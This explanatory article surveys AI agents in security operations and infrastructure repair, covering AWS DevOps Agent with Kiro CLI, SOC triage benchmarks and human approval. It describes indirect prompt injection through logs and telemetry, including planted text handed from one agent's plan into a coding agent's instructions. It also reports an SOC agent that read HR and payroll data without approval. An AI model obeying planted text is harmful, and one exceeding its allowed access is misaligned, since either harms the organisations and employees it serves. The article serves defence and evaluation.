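# AI agents in security operations and infrastructure management: uses, attacks and defences

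## What agents do in security and infrastructure teams

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can look things up and act over many steps. Companies now use agents in the teams that secure and run their computer systems. Some of these agents investigate security alerts. Others work out why an online service has failed, and some also fix it. For this work, agents need permissions that most employees never receive, and they must read records that outsiders can partly write.

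Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers, which used the word for anything from a single model with a tool to teams of models that plan, execute and criticise one another's work.

### The two teams and their alarms

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Analysts examine the alerts and engineers maintain the tools. In *To SOC or not to SOC*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David S explains that organisations often keep the SOC separate from the staff who operate the services, so that the people who manage a system don't also check its logs for trouble.

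Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running, including diagnosing and repairing outages. According to Google's *Introduction* to its book on SRE, an SRE team is responsible for a service's availability, speed and capacity, as well as changes to the service and emergency response. Google's engineers found that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. Repairs are also changes, so a repair proposed by an agent could cause another outage.

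Security and infrastructure teams both depend on telemetry, the data that systems record about their own operation. Telemetry includes logs (text records of single events, such as an error), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load) and traces (records of one request's path through the services that handle it).

The central tool in a SOC is the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the network, correlates them and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a baseline of normal business. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that rules that are too lax miss real incidents, while overly sensitive ones produce so many false alarms that analysts miss the real alerts or reach them late, a condition known as alert fatigue. Some alarms reach the SOC without passing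 through the SIEM. Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, found that 86% of respondents' teams act on alerts from security software on individual machines, 78% on automated SIEM alerts and 77% on reports from users.

SRE teams have similar alarms for slow or failing services. Google uses "alert" for something that needs a person at once and "ticket" for something that can wait a few days. Logs are a third category, which nobody is expected to read unless something else gives them a reason to. For years, therefore, most of what outsiders managed to write into a company's logs went unread. An investigating agent reads this text and may be able to act on it.

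### Diagnosis by hand and repair by script

Suppose an alert reports a jump in 404 errors, which a web server returns when a requested page does not exist. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes how an on-call engineer would traditionally respond. The engineer first judges how serious the problem is. If customers are suffering, the engineer makes the service usable before looking for the cause, perhaps by diverting traffic to machines that still work. The engineer then looks through metrics, logs and traces, forms a hypothesis, and tests it against the records or by making a controlled change and observing the result. Recent changes are a good place to start, so the engineer might first suspect a new release that moved some pages. A broken connection between two services is another possible cause. A stranger scanning the site for forgotten pages would produce the same errors, and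 the SOC would handle that case.

Security analysts work in much the same way, inspecting evidence and revising their theories as results come in. The work is slow and depends on people who know the system. At Google, playbooks, which are instructions written in advance, made repairs roughly three times as fast, although the company still wanted engineers who could think beyond them.

Organisations automated parts of security and infrastructure work long before they had language models. In security, the usual product is a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs a predefined playbook when a particular event occurs, for example to quarantine a machine, block network traffic or revoke a credential. People can read a playbook beforehand to see which actions it contains, but it covers only the events its writers foresaw. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions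 that a badly configured platform may also mistake ordinary behaviour by users or systems for an incident and disrupt service by isolating the systems concerned.

### The agent cycle

Agents automate the investigation as well as the response. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of agents that run IT systems, describe a cycle that holds across most designs:

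1. Something activates the agent. Usually this is an alert, but it can be a ticket or a message in a staff chat, and some agents run on a schedule.
2. The agent queries logs, metrics, traces and system settings. Each result goes back to the model, which chooses the next query, and this can continue for many rounds.
3. The agent settles on a diagnosis and proposes a remediation, meaning an action that contains or repairs the problem, such as blocking an address or rolling back a release.
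4. A person carries out the remediation, or the agent does, or it passes the job to a second agent that can run commands on the affected machines.

An agent that diagnoses a problem and then proposes or carries out the fix is a remediation agent.

Pasquini and colleagues recorded a run in which an agent using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o investigated an alert about 404 errors in a hotel-reservation application. The agent listed the application's running components, fetched the web server's logs and traces, and read the firewall rules. It concluded that a configuration error was preventing the recommendation service from connecting to port 80, the standard port for web traffic, and advised correcting the port setting. The model chose each step as it went, so a different alert or log line could have led it to take different steps.

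This is the main difference from a script, and it lets an agent take on problems that nobody foresaw and for which no playbook exists. But if the agent has a general command line, as this one did, nobody can list in advance everything it might do. In *AI in SRE*, Google's account of its own practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that modern services have grown too large for fixed automation, and that AI coding tools make matters worse by speeding up the rate of change. Google sells AI and cloud services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its engineers also warn that an agent's mistake in production can spread much faster than a person's.

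### Agents that advise and agents that act

An advisory agent stops at the proposal and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous agent carries the action out. Google's scale has more steps between the two:

| Level | What the agent does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Investigate, approve and act |
| 1 | Investigates and suggests | Approve and act |
| 2 | Investigates, and acts after approval | Approve each plan |
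| 3 | Acts alone in well-defined situations | Handle novel problems |
| 4 | Plans several steps, watches the effect, and changes course or undoes its work | Set the limits and review |

Google runs agents with different levels of authority. Its AI Alert system has read-only access and about two minutes to gather facts, which it attaches to the alert with links to the source data. A separate system, AI Operator, can take mitigating action. Nie and colleagues make the same distinction for security work, where summarising alerts carries a very different risk from patching production code or changing access permissions. Advice can also cause harm, because an engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis will carry out the wrong repair.

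It is hard to establish how many teams have reached the higher levels because the better surveys count AI of every sort. Their figures are best read as upper limits on the use of agents. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools in their SOC, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% often have no agreed way of checking the output. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of surveyed organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, but the most common use was detecting phishing emails, which does not require an agent.

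### Hostile input and privileged output

Many office programs now include an agent that reads documents and drafts replies. Agents in security and infrastructure are more exposed to attack than most of these, because of both what they read and what they do.

The agents' input comes partly from attackers. A SOC studies what attackers do, so its evidence includes text they wrote, such as the body of a phishing email, the name of a malicious file, or the username tried in a failed login. SRE telemetry has the same weakness, because a web server may log the address a visitor requested and other details the visitor's browser supplied. An attacker can therefore put text into telemetry without breaking in, by sending ordinary requests to a public service. This is known as telemetry injection.

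Indirect prompt injection means planting text in data that an agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. (In the direct form, the attacker types to the model as its user.) Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace it to language models' failure to keep instructions separate from data. The operator's orders and the retrieved log entries both reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts the model should obey. A planted sentence may therefore work as an order, or as false evidence that suggests a plausible cause and a harmful fix. False evidence is harder to filter out because real error messages also suggest causes and fixes.

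The cycle ends with a privileged action. Someone who manipulates a customer-service chatbot may get an embarrassing answer, but someone who manipulates a security or infrastructure agent could get it to change firewall rules, install software or disable accounts.

The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply it by giving each agent an identity distinct from any human user's and granting access on demand, so that an agent never works with the standing credentials of the engineer who built it. A stricter version is the closed action list, a fixed set of permitted actions from which the agent must choose. Least privilege limits how much damage an agent can do, but the agent can still choose the wrong permitted action. For example, an agent that may roll back releases can still roll back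 the release that closed a security hole. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers have built agents that can act before working out how to limit their authority or audit their behaviour.

Human approval means that a person must accept an action before the agent may carry it out. It can catch errors of any origin if the person actually examines the proposal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, says users may tire of the requests and click through them, which leaves only the appearance of oversight. SOC analysts already suffer from alert fatigue, and approval requests add to their load. If an attacker has tampered with the telemetry, a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is judging a conclusion drawn from false evidence. Google requires any system built for agents to support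 dry runs, which predict an action's effects without changing anything, so the reviewer has something to check besides the agent's own explanation.

Many defenders also put a detector in front of the agent to screen out hostile text. Its recall is the share of hostile inputs it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks. Both numbers are needed to judge a detector, since one that blocks everything has perfect recall. If 10 out of 10,000 log entries were hostile, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch nine of them. It would also block about 100 harmless entries, any of which the agent might have needed to find the fault. An attacker can also keep rewording the text until a version gets through. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone, and recommends limits on tools and actions that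 no text in the model's input can override.

### Three separate problems

Attackers can also use agents to break into systems. Defenders can't limit these agents' permissions or require them to get approval, so the measures above do not apply. Defenders still have ordinary security work, such as fixing vulnerabilities and detecting intruders, but the attacker may move faster than a human would. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate subject from the security of agents that companies deploy for legitimate purposes.

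Attackers can also manipulate the defender's agents by planting text that the agents read or by exploiting flaws in the software around the model. The attackers may then be able to use the permissions that the company gave the agents to protect itself.

The remaining problem is that, even without an attacker, an agent can misjudge genuine telemetry and damage the system it was supposed to repair. A detector for hostile text is useless in that case because there is none to detect, but least privilege and a competent reviewer still help. Even a correct list of safe actions may not be enough, since whether an action is safe depends on the circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of removing a group of servers from the pool that handles traffic, which may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk when the region is at peak load.

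## From alarm to code fix: a multi-step remediation agent on Amazon's cloud

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a remediation agent called AWS DevOps Agent, which it had renamed AWS Ops Agent by early December 2026. In a customer walkthrough, *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, AWS connects it to a second agent, Kiro CLI, the command-line version of Amazon's AI coding tool. The coding tool has been linked to a disruption at AWS in December 2025. DevOps Agent finds the cause of an incident and plans a repair, Kiro edits the code, and a developer approves the edit.

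The walkthrough uses a small website with a few servers and a database. Text files called templates describe this infrastructure, and an AWS service builds what they specify. Changing one line of a template can enlarge a server or open it to the internet, so an agent can change the infrastructure by editing these files.

| Stage | What it reads | What it can change | Identity it acts under | Where a person can step in |
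| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Metrics | Starts an investigation | AWS's event services | Nowhere, once it is set up |
| Investigation and plan | Metrics, logs, code, deployment history | Tickets and support cases | A role in the customer's account, ideally read-only | An engineer can message the agent as it works |
| Hand-over | The finished plan | A message queue | Small connecting programs | Nowhere |
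| Code repair | The plan, the code, a file of standing rules | A copy of the code, and whatever else its commands can reach | A build job | Nowhere |
| Review | The edit and the agent's reasons | The main version of the code | A developer | Approve or reject |
| Deployment | The approved code | The live system | The deployment pipeline | Nowhere in AWS's example |

### The alarm and the investigation

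Suppose the processor load on the web servers stays high. Amazon's monitoring service raises an alarm, which triggers a rule that runs a short program, and the program starts an investigation by DevOps Agent. AWS publishes instructions for setting this up. Other companies' monitoring products can also start an investigation by sending a message to a web address, which AWS protects with a signature or a secret key. A stranger can't forge that message but can still start an investigation by sending the website enough requests to set off the alarm.

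DevOps Agent then collects metrics, logs and deployment history. It may also read the application's code and the labels staff have attached to servers and databases. It does this under a role, which is AWS's term for an identity with its own permissions. When a customer activates the agent through AWS's support console, AWS creates a role that only the DevOps Agent service can use, and only for that customer's account. In its security documentation of June 2026, AWS advised customers to keep such roles read-only. It added that the agent's own tools could in any case change nothing except by opening tickets and support cases.

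Read-only access can still leak information. The agent does not remove personal data from the summaries of its findings, which may go to ticketing systems and staff chats. AWS asks customers to redact such data before it reaches the logs. The agent records each reasoning step and action in a journal that it cannot alter later, so an attacker who misleads the agent can't use it to erase the evidence.

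An outsider has the most influence at this stage, through the logs. AWS acknowledges that logs can carry planted instructions. It says the models behind the agent come with classifiers that detect these instructions, but gives no recall or false-positive rate. It also makes customers responsible for connecting only data that is unlikely to contain an attack. The owner of a public website can't fully meet that condition, because the site's logs record what strangers send to it.

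An attacker may be able to exploit the agent by sending traffic, without planting any text. AWS explains that when heavy traffic exceeds the limit on how many copies of a program can run at once, the agent may recommend raising that limit. If the traffic is junk, the agent's diagnosis is still correct, because the limit is too low for that traffic, but the customer will pay to serve it. DevOps Agent also keeps memories of past investigations for use in later ones, so an uncorrected wrong diagnosis could affect the next investigation.

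### The hand-over

The investigation ends with a mitigation plan, which contains a summary of the proposed action, the reasons for it and step-by-step instructions. For the overloaded servers, the plan might be to enlarge them or to undo a release that made each request take more computing power.

When the plan is finished, DevOps Agent sends a notice. One program receives the notice, fetches the plan and queues it. Another takes the plan from the queue and starts a build job, which runs on a temporary machine of the kind developers use to compile and test software. A script there rewrites the plan as a prompt for Kiro, without anyone having to agree with the diagnosis first.

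The hand-over makes planted text more dangerous. DevOps Agent reads a log entry as evidence about the incident, but if part of that entry ends up in the plan, Kiro receives it as part of its instructions. AWS's June documentation described DevOps Agent's inability to change resources as a safeguard against planted instructions. That safeguard works when the plan goes to a person, but in this pipeline the plan goes to another agent that can write files and run commands.

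AWS has published a similar pipeline for planned upgrades to Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run applications across groups of machines. This pipeline also passes DevOps Agent's findings to Kiro, which opens a proposal for review. It would be harder for an outsider to trigger, because it starts with an upgrade notice from AWS instead of an alarm about the customer's traffic.

### The repair and the review

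Because nobody is present to confirm Kiro's actions, the pipeline approves in advance its tools for reading files, writing files, searching text and running shell commands. AWS describes this as least privilege, but shell access lets Kiro do anything that the build job's permissions allow. The walkthrough does not list those permissions, though the job must at least be able to copy the code, upload a changed version, open a proposal for review and retrieve Kiro's access key. In separate guidance on coding agents, which uses Kiro as its running example, AWS ranks injected instructions first among the risks.

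Kiro also reads a steering file, a set of standing rules kept with the code. Under these rules, Kiro may change at most three files. It may not add files or dependencies (outside software that the application relies on), delete anything, or change the files that define the pipeline. If the plan is ambiguous, Kiro should change nothing. But the rules are text that a model reads, so planted text could lead Kiro to ignore them.

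After the edit, conventional software counts the changed files, looks for changes to protected ones and checks that the code and templates have valid syntax. Clever wording can't get an edit past these checks, so they are more dependable than the steering file. But they cover only the edited files, and a command that Kiro ran could have had other effects. A file with valid syntax can also still contain the wrong repair, and AWS does not include a test of the application at this stage.

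If the edit passes, the build job opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version of the code. The title gives the proposed action, and the description gives DevOps Agent's reasoning. Once a developer approves and merges the edit, the deployment pipeline applies it to the live system. AWS says this approval is the only step in the process that involves a person.

A developer can read an edit to three files fairly quickly, but checking the diagnosis takes longer. The agent that made the diagnosis also wrote the explanation in the pull request, so a careful reviewer has to go back to the telemetry and repeat part of the investigation. That uses up some of the time the pipeline saves.

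The reviewer can also become the slowest part of the process. According to AWS, Property Finder built a system that goes from alert to repair pull request in 14 minutes. AWS advertises that on-call engineers using DevOps Agent will "wake up to a root cause", but a repair that the Kiro pipeline produces overnight still can't go live until someone is awake to review it.

Customers therefore have a reason to remove the reviewer. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think constantly waiting for human approval defeats the purpose of automation. Amazon released a preview of AWS Greenlight on 1 December 2026 to address this. Customers write rules for their agents, and Greenlight uses mathematical proofs to verify that the agents will follow them. Such a proof might guarantee that an agent never deletes a database, but it would not show whether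 the overloaded servers needed enlarging, which the reviewer of this pull request has to decide.

### Direct changes to the live system

DevOps Agent can now also make some repairs itself. AWS introduced "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, according to its *What's new* page. These are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default, and AWS attributes each one in its logs to the person who approved it.

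A customer who wants these actions must register a second role with wider permissions, for which AWS provides a ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. This role only sets an upper limit. When the agent carries out an operation, it receives temporary permissions only for what the person approved. Every write needs a new approval, and AWS publishes a list of supported actions. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes setting up the feature soon after its release.

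AWS has since added to the feature. On 20 November it expanded the actions available in outside services such as GitHub, which stores code, and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff. The 2 December entry in AWS's *Document history* describes mitigation plans that run one stage at a time and that a person can stop or roll back. AWS says that before each action, the agent shows the exact operation, its target and how to undo it, and checks that the action is safe to apply. Afterwards, it checks whether the problem has gone.

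Directed actions give the agent less freedom than the Kiro pipeline does. Kiro can run any command its build job permits, and a person sees the result only at the end. With a directed action, a person approves the specific operation before it happens. But a directed action changes the live system immediately, whereas a code edit must first go through the customer's deployment pipeline, which may include tests. Customers who turn on directed actions give up the safeguard in the June documentation, since the agent now has tools that can change their infrastructure, and they depend much more on the person who approves each action.

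### Amazon's performance figures

When AWS made DevOps Agent generally available, it said preview customers and partners had reported up to 75% lower mean time to resolution, the average time to resolve an incident. They also reported 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding the root cause. AWS does not say how many incidents these figures cover or who judged whether a diagnosis was right. "Up to 75%" is a maximum, so the typical reduction may be much smaller.

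AWS reports that Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, used the agent to resolve one disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without it. The agent traced the fault to a program's configuration and found internal documentation that staff had not discovered. AWS also reports that Zenchef, a restaurant software company, finished an investigation with the agent in 20 to 30 minutes and thought it would have taken one to two hours by hand. Both time savings depend on guesses about how long people would have needed.

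Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, reports a lower accuracy of 84%, quoted on AWS's customer stories page. In 100 incidents, an agent would make six wrong diagnoses at 94% accuracy and 16 at 84%. In the Kiro pipeline, each wrong diagnosis could lead to a pull request for the wrong repair.

AWS also ran a controlled test on database incidents, and the mean time to resolution fell from 52 minutes to 14. For this test the agent had a custom "skill", written instructions that gave it an expert's decision tree for five kinds of database failure. The result is good evidence that the agent can help with failures an expert has already described, but weaker evidence about unforeseen failures, which are the main reason to use an agent instead of a script.

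None of these figures comes from an independent test. AWS suggests having the agent investigate an incident that the customer's team already looked into during the past 30 days. The team can get a better idea of the agent's accuracy by comparing its diagnosis with their own, as long as the agent can't find the answer in the old ticket.

### Benchmarks that break things on purpose

Researchers avoid arguments about the true cause of an incident by creating the fault themselves. AIOpsLab, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research, is built for this. Pasquini and colleagues also used it to test attacks on agents. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that detect unintended changes to system settings, describes how AIOpsLab works. The framework starts a live application made of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. It sends the application simulated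 traffic, injects a fault and gives an agent the telemetry.

The framework covers four tasks. Suppose the testers have cut the memory available to a database, which makes the web servers slow:

1. In detection, the agent has to notice that something is wrong.
2. In localisation, it has to name the database as the faulty part, even though the web servers show the symptoms.
3. In diagnosis, it has to identify the reduced memory as the cause.
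4. In mitigation, it has to get the application working again.

*RIVA* compares its own agents with AIOpsLab's ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool use. Most existing agents work this way, including the one Pasquini and colleagues recorded investigating 404 errors, so the ReAct agent is a sensible baseline. However, a poor result for a ReAct agent could be due to the tools and the prompt as much as the model.

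Faults are hard to create reliably. An injection can fail, and Kubernetes automatically restarts programs that crash, so the fault may vanish before the agent being tested looks for it. That agent could lose marks for failing to find a problem that no longer exists. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding root causes, uses three agents to plan, inject and verify its faults. They work on four machines that run two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 microservices and a train-ticket service with 41. Before each attempt, one of the three agents restores the system to a clean state. The benchmark drops any case that still fails verification after three corrections.

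Even when the fault is real, an agent may name the right cause by luck, for instance by always blaming the most recent change. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores the reasoning as well as the answer. For 400 of its cases, it compares the diagnosis with the key evidence in each type of telemetry. For another 103, it uses the chain of causes connecting the fault to the symptoms. Across two competitions, 6,093 teams worked on these cases.

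This kind of scoring would be useful for the Kiro pipeline, where the reviewer relies on the agent's stated reasons. Nie and colleagues similarly argue that a security agent may complete its task but ignore evidence, go beyond its assignment or misuse its permissions along the way, and that a score for the final result would not reveal this.

The 400 cases and *Cloud-OpsBench* both use Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google also called HipsterShop. Its code is public, so current models have probably seen it in training. An agent could do well on these benchmarks and still struggle with a company's own system, which may be much larger and contain private code that no model has seen.

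### Why repairs are harder to score

Testers can score a diagnosis by comparing it with the fault they injected, but there is rarely a single right repair. If a new release slows the servers, an engineer could roll it back, correct the code, add servers or turn off the new feature. The best choice depends on how urgent the problem is and what each option would cost.

Testers therefore have to judge a repair by the state of the system afterwards. They can test a diagnosis on recorded telemetry, but testing a repair requires a live system that responds to it, and they have to restore that system before every attempt.

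Testers also have to decide what counts as a working repair. Restarting a program may stop the symptoms for an hour, so a repair that soon fails could pass a five-minute test. A longer test would still miss some bad repairs. If an application fails because it lacks permission to read a file, an agent could stop the errors by giving everyone access to the file. The application would then run normally and pass a test that measured only errors and response times. Testers can add checks for security and for effects on other services, but they can only check for harms they anticipate.

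Code repairs are even harder to score, because an edit has no effect until someone deploys it. Testers would have to deploy the edit to a copy of the system and recreate the original fault, including the traffic that caused it.

Amazon's figures cover speed and the accuracy of diagnoses, but AWS gives no success rate for the changes Kiro makes. Mean time to resolution is a poor substitute, since a team may close an incident when the alarm stops and open a new one when the fault returns. A company that uses the pipeline could learn more by counting how many of Kiro's pull requests its developers reject and how many of the merged ones they later have to undo.

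## Agents that investigate security alerts, and the analysts who rely on them

After an agent repairs a server, the server's behaviour gives some sign of whether the repair worked. But a security agent often finishes by closing an alert as harmless, and then there may be no sign of whether it was right. If it was wrong, the attacker carries on and nobody looks at the alert again.

Triage means deciding whether to close an alert or investigate it further. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), SOCs usually give triage to junior "Tier 1" analysts, who pass serious cases to more experienced colleagues. The work is monotonous and high-pressure, so many of these analysts burn out and leave, which gives SOCs good reason to automate triage.

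### From a suspicious login to a verdict

An employee's account shows a login from Lisbon and, twelve minutes later, another from Singapore. Nobody can travel that fast, so the SIEM raises an "impossible travel" alert. A thief may have the employee's password. Or the employee may have turned on a VPN, which routes traffic through another location, in which case both logins are genuine.

The agent starts with enrichment, which means adding facts that the alert lacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail, because two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC while building an agent for it. For a typical alert, an analyst checks an outside address against services that track malicious ones, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. The analyst then uses two more systems to identify the device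 and its owner. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. For the login alert, an agent would look up both addresses and check whether the employee had used either before.

The next step is correlation, which means comparing the alert with other events. If fifty failed attempts preceded the Singapore login, or the account then began forwarding its email to a stranger, theft is likely. If dozens of colleagues log in from the same Singapore address, it probably belongs to the company's VPN. Some of this evidence may be text that the attacker chose, which could include instructions to the agent.

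The agent then reaches a verdict, usually benign, malicious or uncertain. A benign verdict closes the alert. If the verdict is malicious, the agent proposes containment, such as ending the account's open sessions, forcing a new password or disabling the account. The SOC may restrict the agent to a short list of such actions.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated what happens when the agent acts on its own verdicts, using 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, which took 76 reviews a day, the simulated SOC contained 32 of the attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the agent closed alerts it judged benign and isolated the user or machine when it was at least 80% confident of an attack. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell to six a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks because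 the agent had closed others as benign.

The automatic version also took about 16 containment actions a day, two of them against innocent activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. With a stricter threshold of 95%, it still took 1.3 wrongful actions a day. Those mistakes are a nuisance, but somebody soon complains about them, which doesn't happen when the agent closes an alert about a real attack.

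### Access to employee records

An agent enriching an alert has a reason to read about people. An employee's leave or travel records, for example, could help explain the login from Singapore.

Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes an agent in the SOC of a large financial services firm that could search logs, summarise alerts, draft tickets and suggest responses. An audit found that during a phishing investigation the agent had queried HR and payroll data without approval, to "gather full employee context". No attacker was involved, and Patel attributes the queries to a vague prompt and overly broad access.

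Patel does not name the firm, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is plausible. A security tester interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that exposed all employees' salaries.

Read-only permissions would not have protected the financial firm, because the harm came from reading data. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built has tighter limits. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, and its model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses never leave the organisation. It can still look up who owns a device, because investigating alerts requires this information.

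Patel warns that pilot projects tend to give agents broad access that nobody later reviews. The column recommends giving each agent a named owner and access only to specific logs, and recording whether the agent suggested an action or carried it out. This record would show where analysts routinely accept the agent's advice without scrutiny.

### What practitioners delegate and what they keep

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three "red teamers", who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. All of them had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. The questions covered chatbots as well as agents. The answers are opinions, and some are about models that are now old.

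The interviewees were happiest to delegate reading and writing. Almost all found language models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the constant stream of reports about attackers and their methods. Some used them to write SIEM searches or to train new staff. One engineer was testing automatic incident reports when interviewed, and later told the researchers that the SOC had put them into production.

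One analyst's SOC built a tool to analyse more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and the analyst was pleasantly surprised by the results. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response, including triage of impossible travel alerts.

Most interviewees nevertheless wanted help with triage more than they wanted it automated. They were particularly reluctant to let a language model decide when to raise an alarm. One red teamer said: "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." They disagreed about automated containment. One analyst argued that acting late is worse than locking the wrong account, which an administrator can unlock the next day, while another considered any automated action too risky. The answer surely depends on the target, since a mistaken containment could, as one manager pointed out, isolate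 a critical server or block a business partner's domain.

Much of the reluctance arose because the models lacked information about the organisation. The same manager had seen a language model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as suspicious. Without the backup schedule, a large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft. About half of the interviewees blamed their own SOCs for such errors, saying they had failed to give the model the right information.

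The researchers also asked them to rate five risks. Over-reliance came top in almost every interview, ahead of invented facts, data leaks, bias and declining performance over time. They worried that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many interviewees also raised planted instructions and poisoned data without being asked.

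The manager who had seen the backups flagged expected the change to be gradual. People would skip one review because the tool had been working well, then another, until the model was making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. Many interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms, but that would create more work for the analysts the models were supposed to relieve.

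They often did not use the safeguards they recommended. For instance, nearly all favoured having the model retrieve the organisation's own records before answering, but only one reported doing so. Many felt competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology anyway.

### How accurate the agents are

Vendors often report how much work their agents take over. Microsoft's Triage Agent handles about 80% of alerts from Defender, the company's security software, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, an article on the Russian trade site SecurityLab. The Russian company Positive Technologies has an agent that closes 68% of incidents without an analyst and is aiming for 90%, according to Antipov (2026) in *MaxPatrol O2 уже закрывает 68% инцидентов без аналитика и целится в 90%*. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because an agent could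 reach 100% by closing every alert without reading it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines the attacks that agents miss. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and had agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each agent started with a single alert and had to decide what else to search for. The agents followed five common designs, and all used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

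The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The best design, which was also the simplest, made at most three searches before deciding.

The transcripts show that these failures arose partly because the agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety, when they might only have searched for the wrong thing. One of the five, a ReAct agent, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking agents to check their own work also made the results worse. The two designs that did this corrected 41 wrong verdicts in total but changed 211 right ones to wrong.

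Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA that divides the job among several agents. A Strategist gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. An Adversary looks for flaws in the proposal without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge decides or asks for more evidence. The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough.

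In one case, a user had logged in to a mail account seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack on the grounds that it was too fast for a person. The Adversary produced the counterargument that there were no failed logins and that every login came from the same internal address, as would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

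AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and it cost about 11 cents per alert. The debate between the agents doesn't seem to have caught the extra attacks, since all 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it cancelled a false alarm. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. Better evidence gathering probably explains most of the improvement.

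The test was also easier than a real alert queue. Two rules that detect web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have raised no false alarms and missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues didn't give the agents that shortcut, but they did tune AIDA's instructions on other alerts from the same recording. AIDA missed all three alerts for another kind of scanning and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. On a second recording with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

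In another benchmark, *SIR-Bench* (2026), the agent detected attacks at a similar rate but failed to dismiss many more false alarms. It caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. *SIR-Bench* reports that experienced analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from SOC operational data, so they are only a rough guide to how analysts would have done on the same cases. The agent did worst on malicious files, where it had little telemetry.

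*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on a wider range of incident analysis and concluded that they still need better reasoning and reliability before being given control.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), analysts using an AI agent from the company Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster than those working by hand, and were 22–29% more accurate. The study had 148 participants, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*. They investigated only two alerts, one about cloud storage and the other about a failed login, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed and Consistency*. Two alerts are too few to establish how often the agent is wrong, or what analysts do when it is.

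### A small miss rate when attacks are rare

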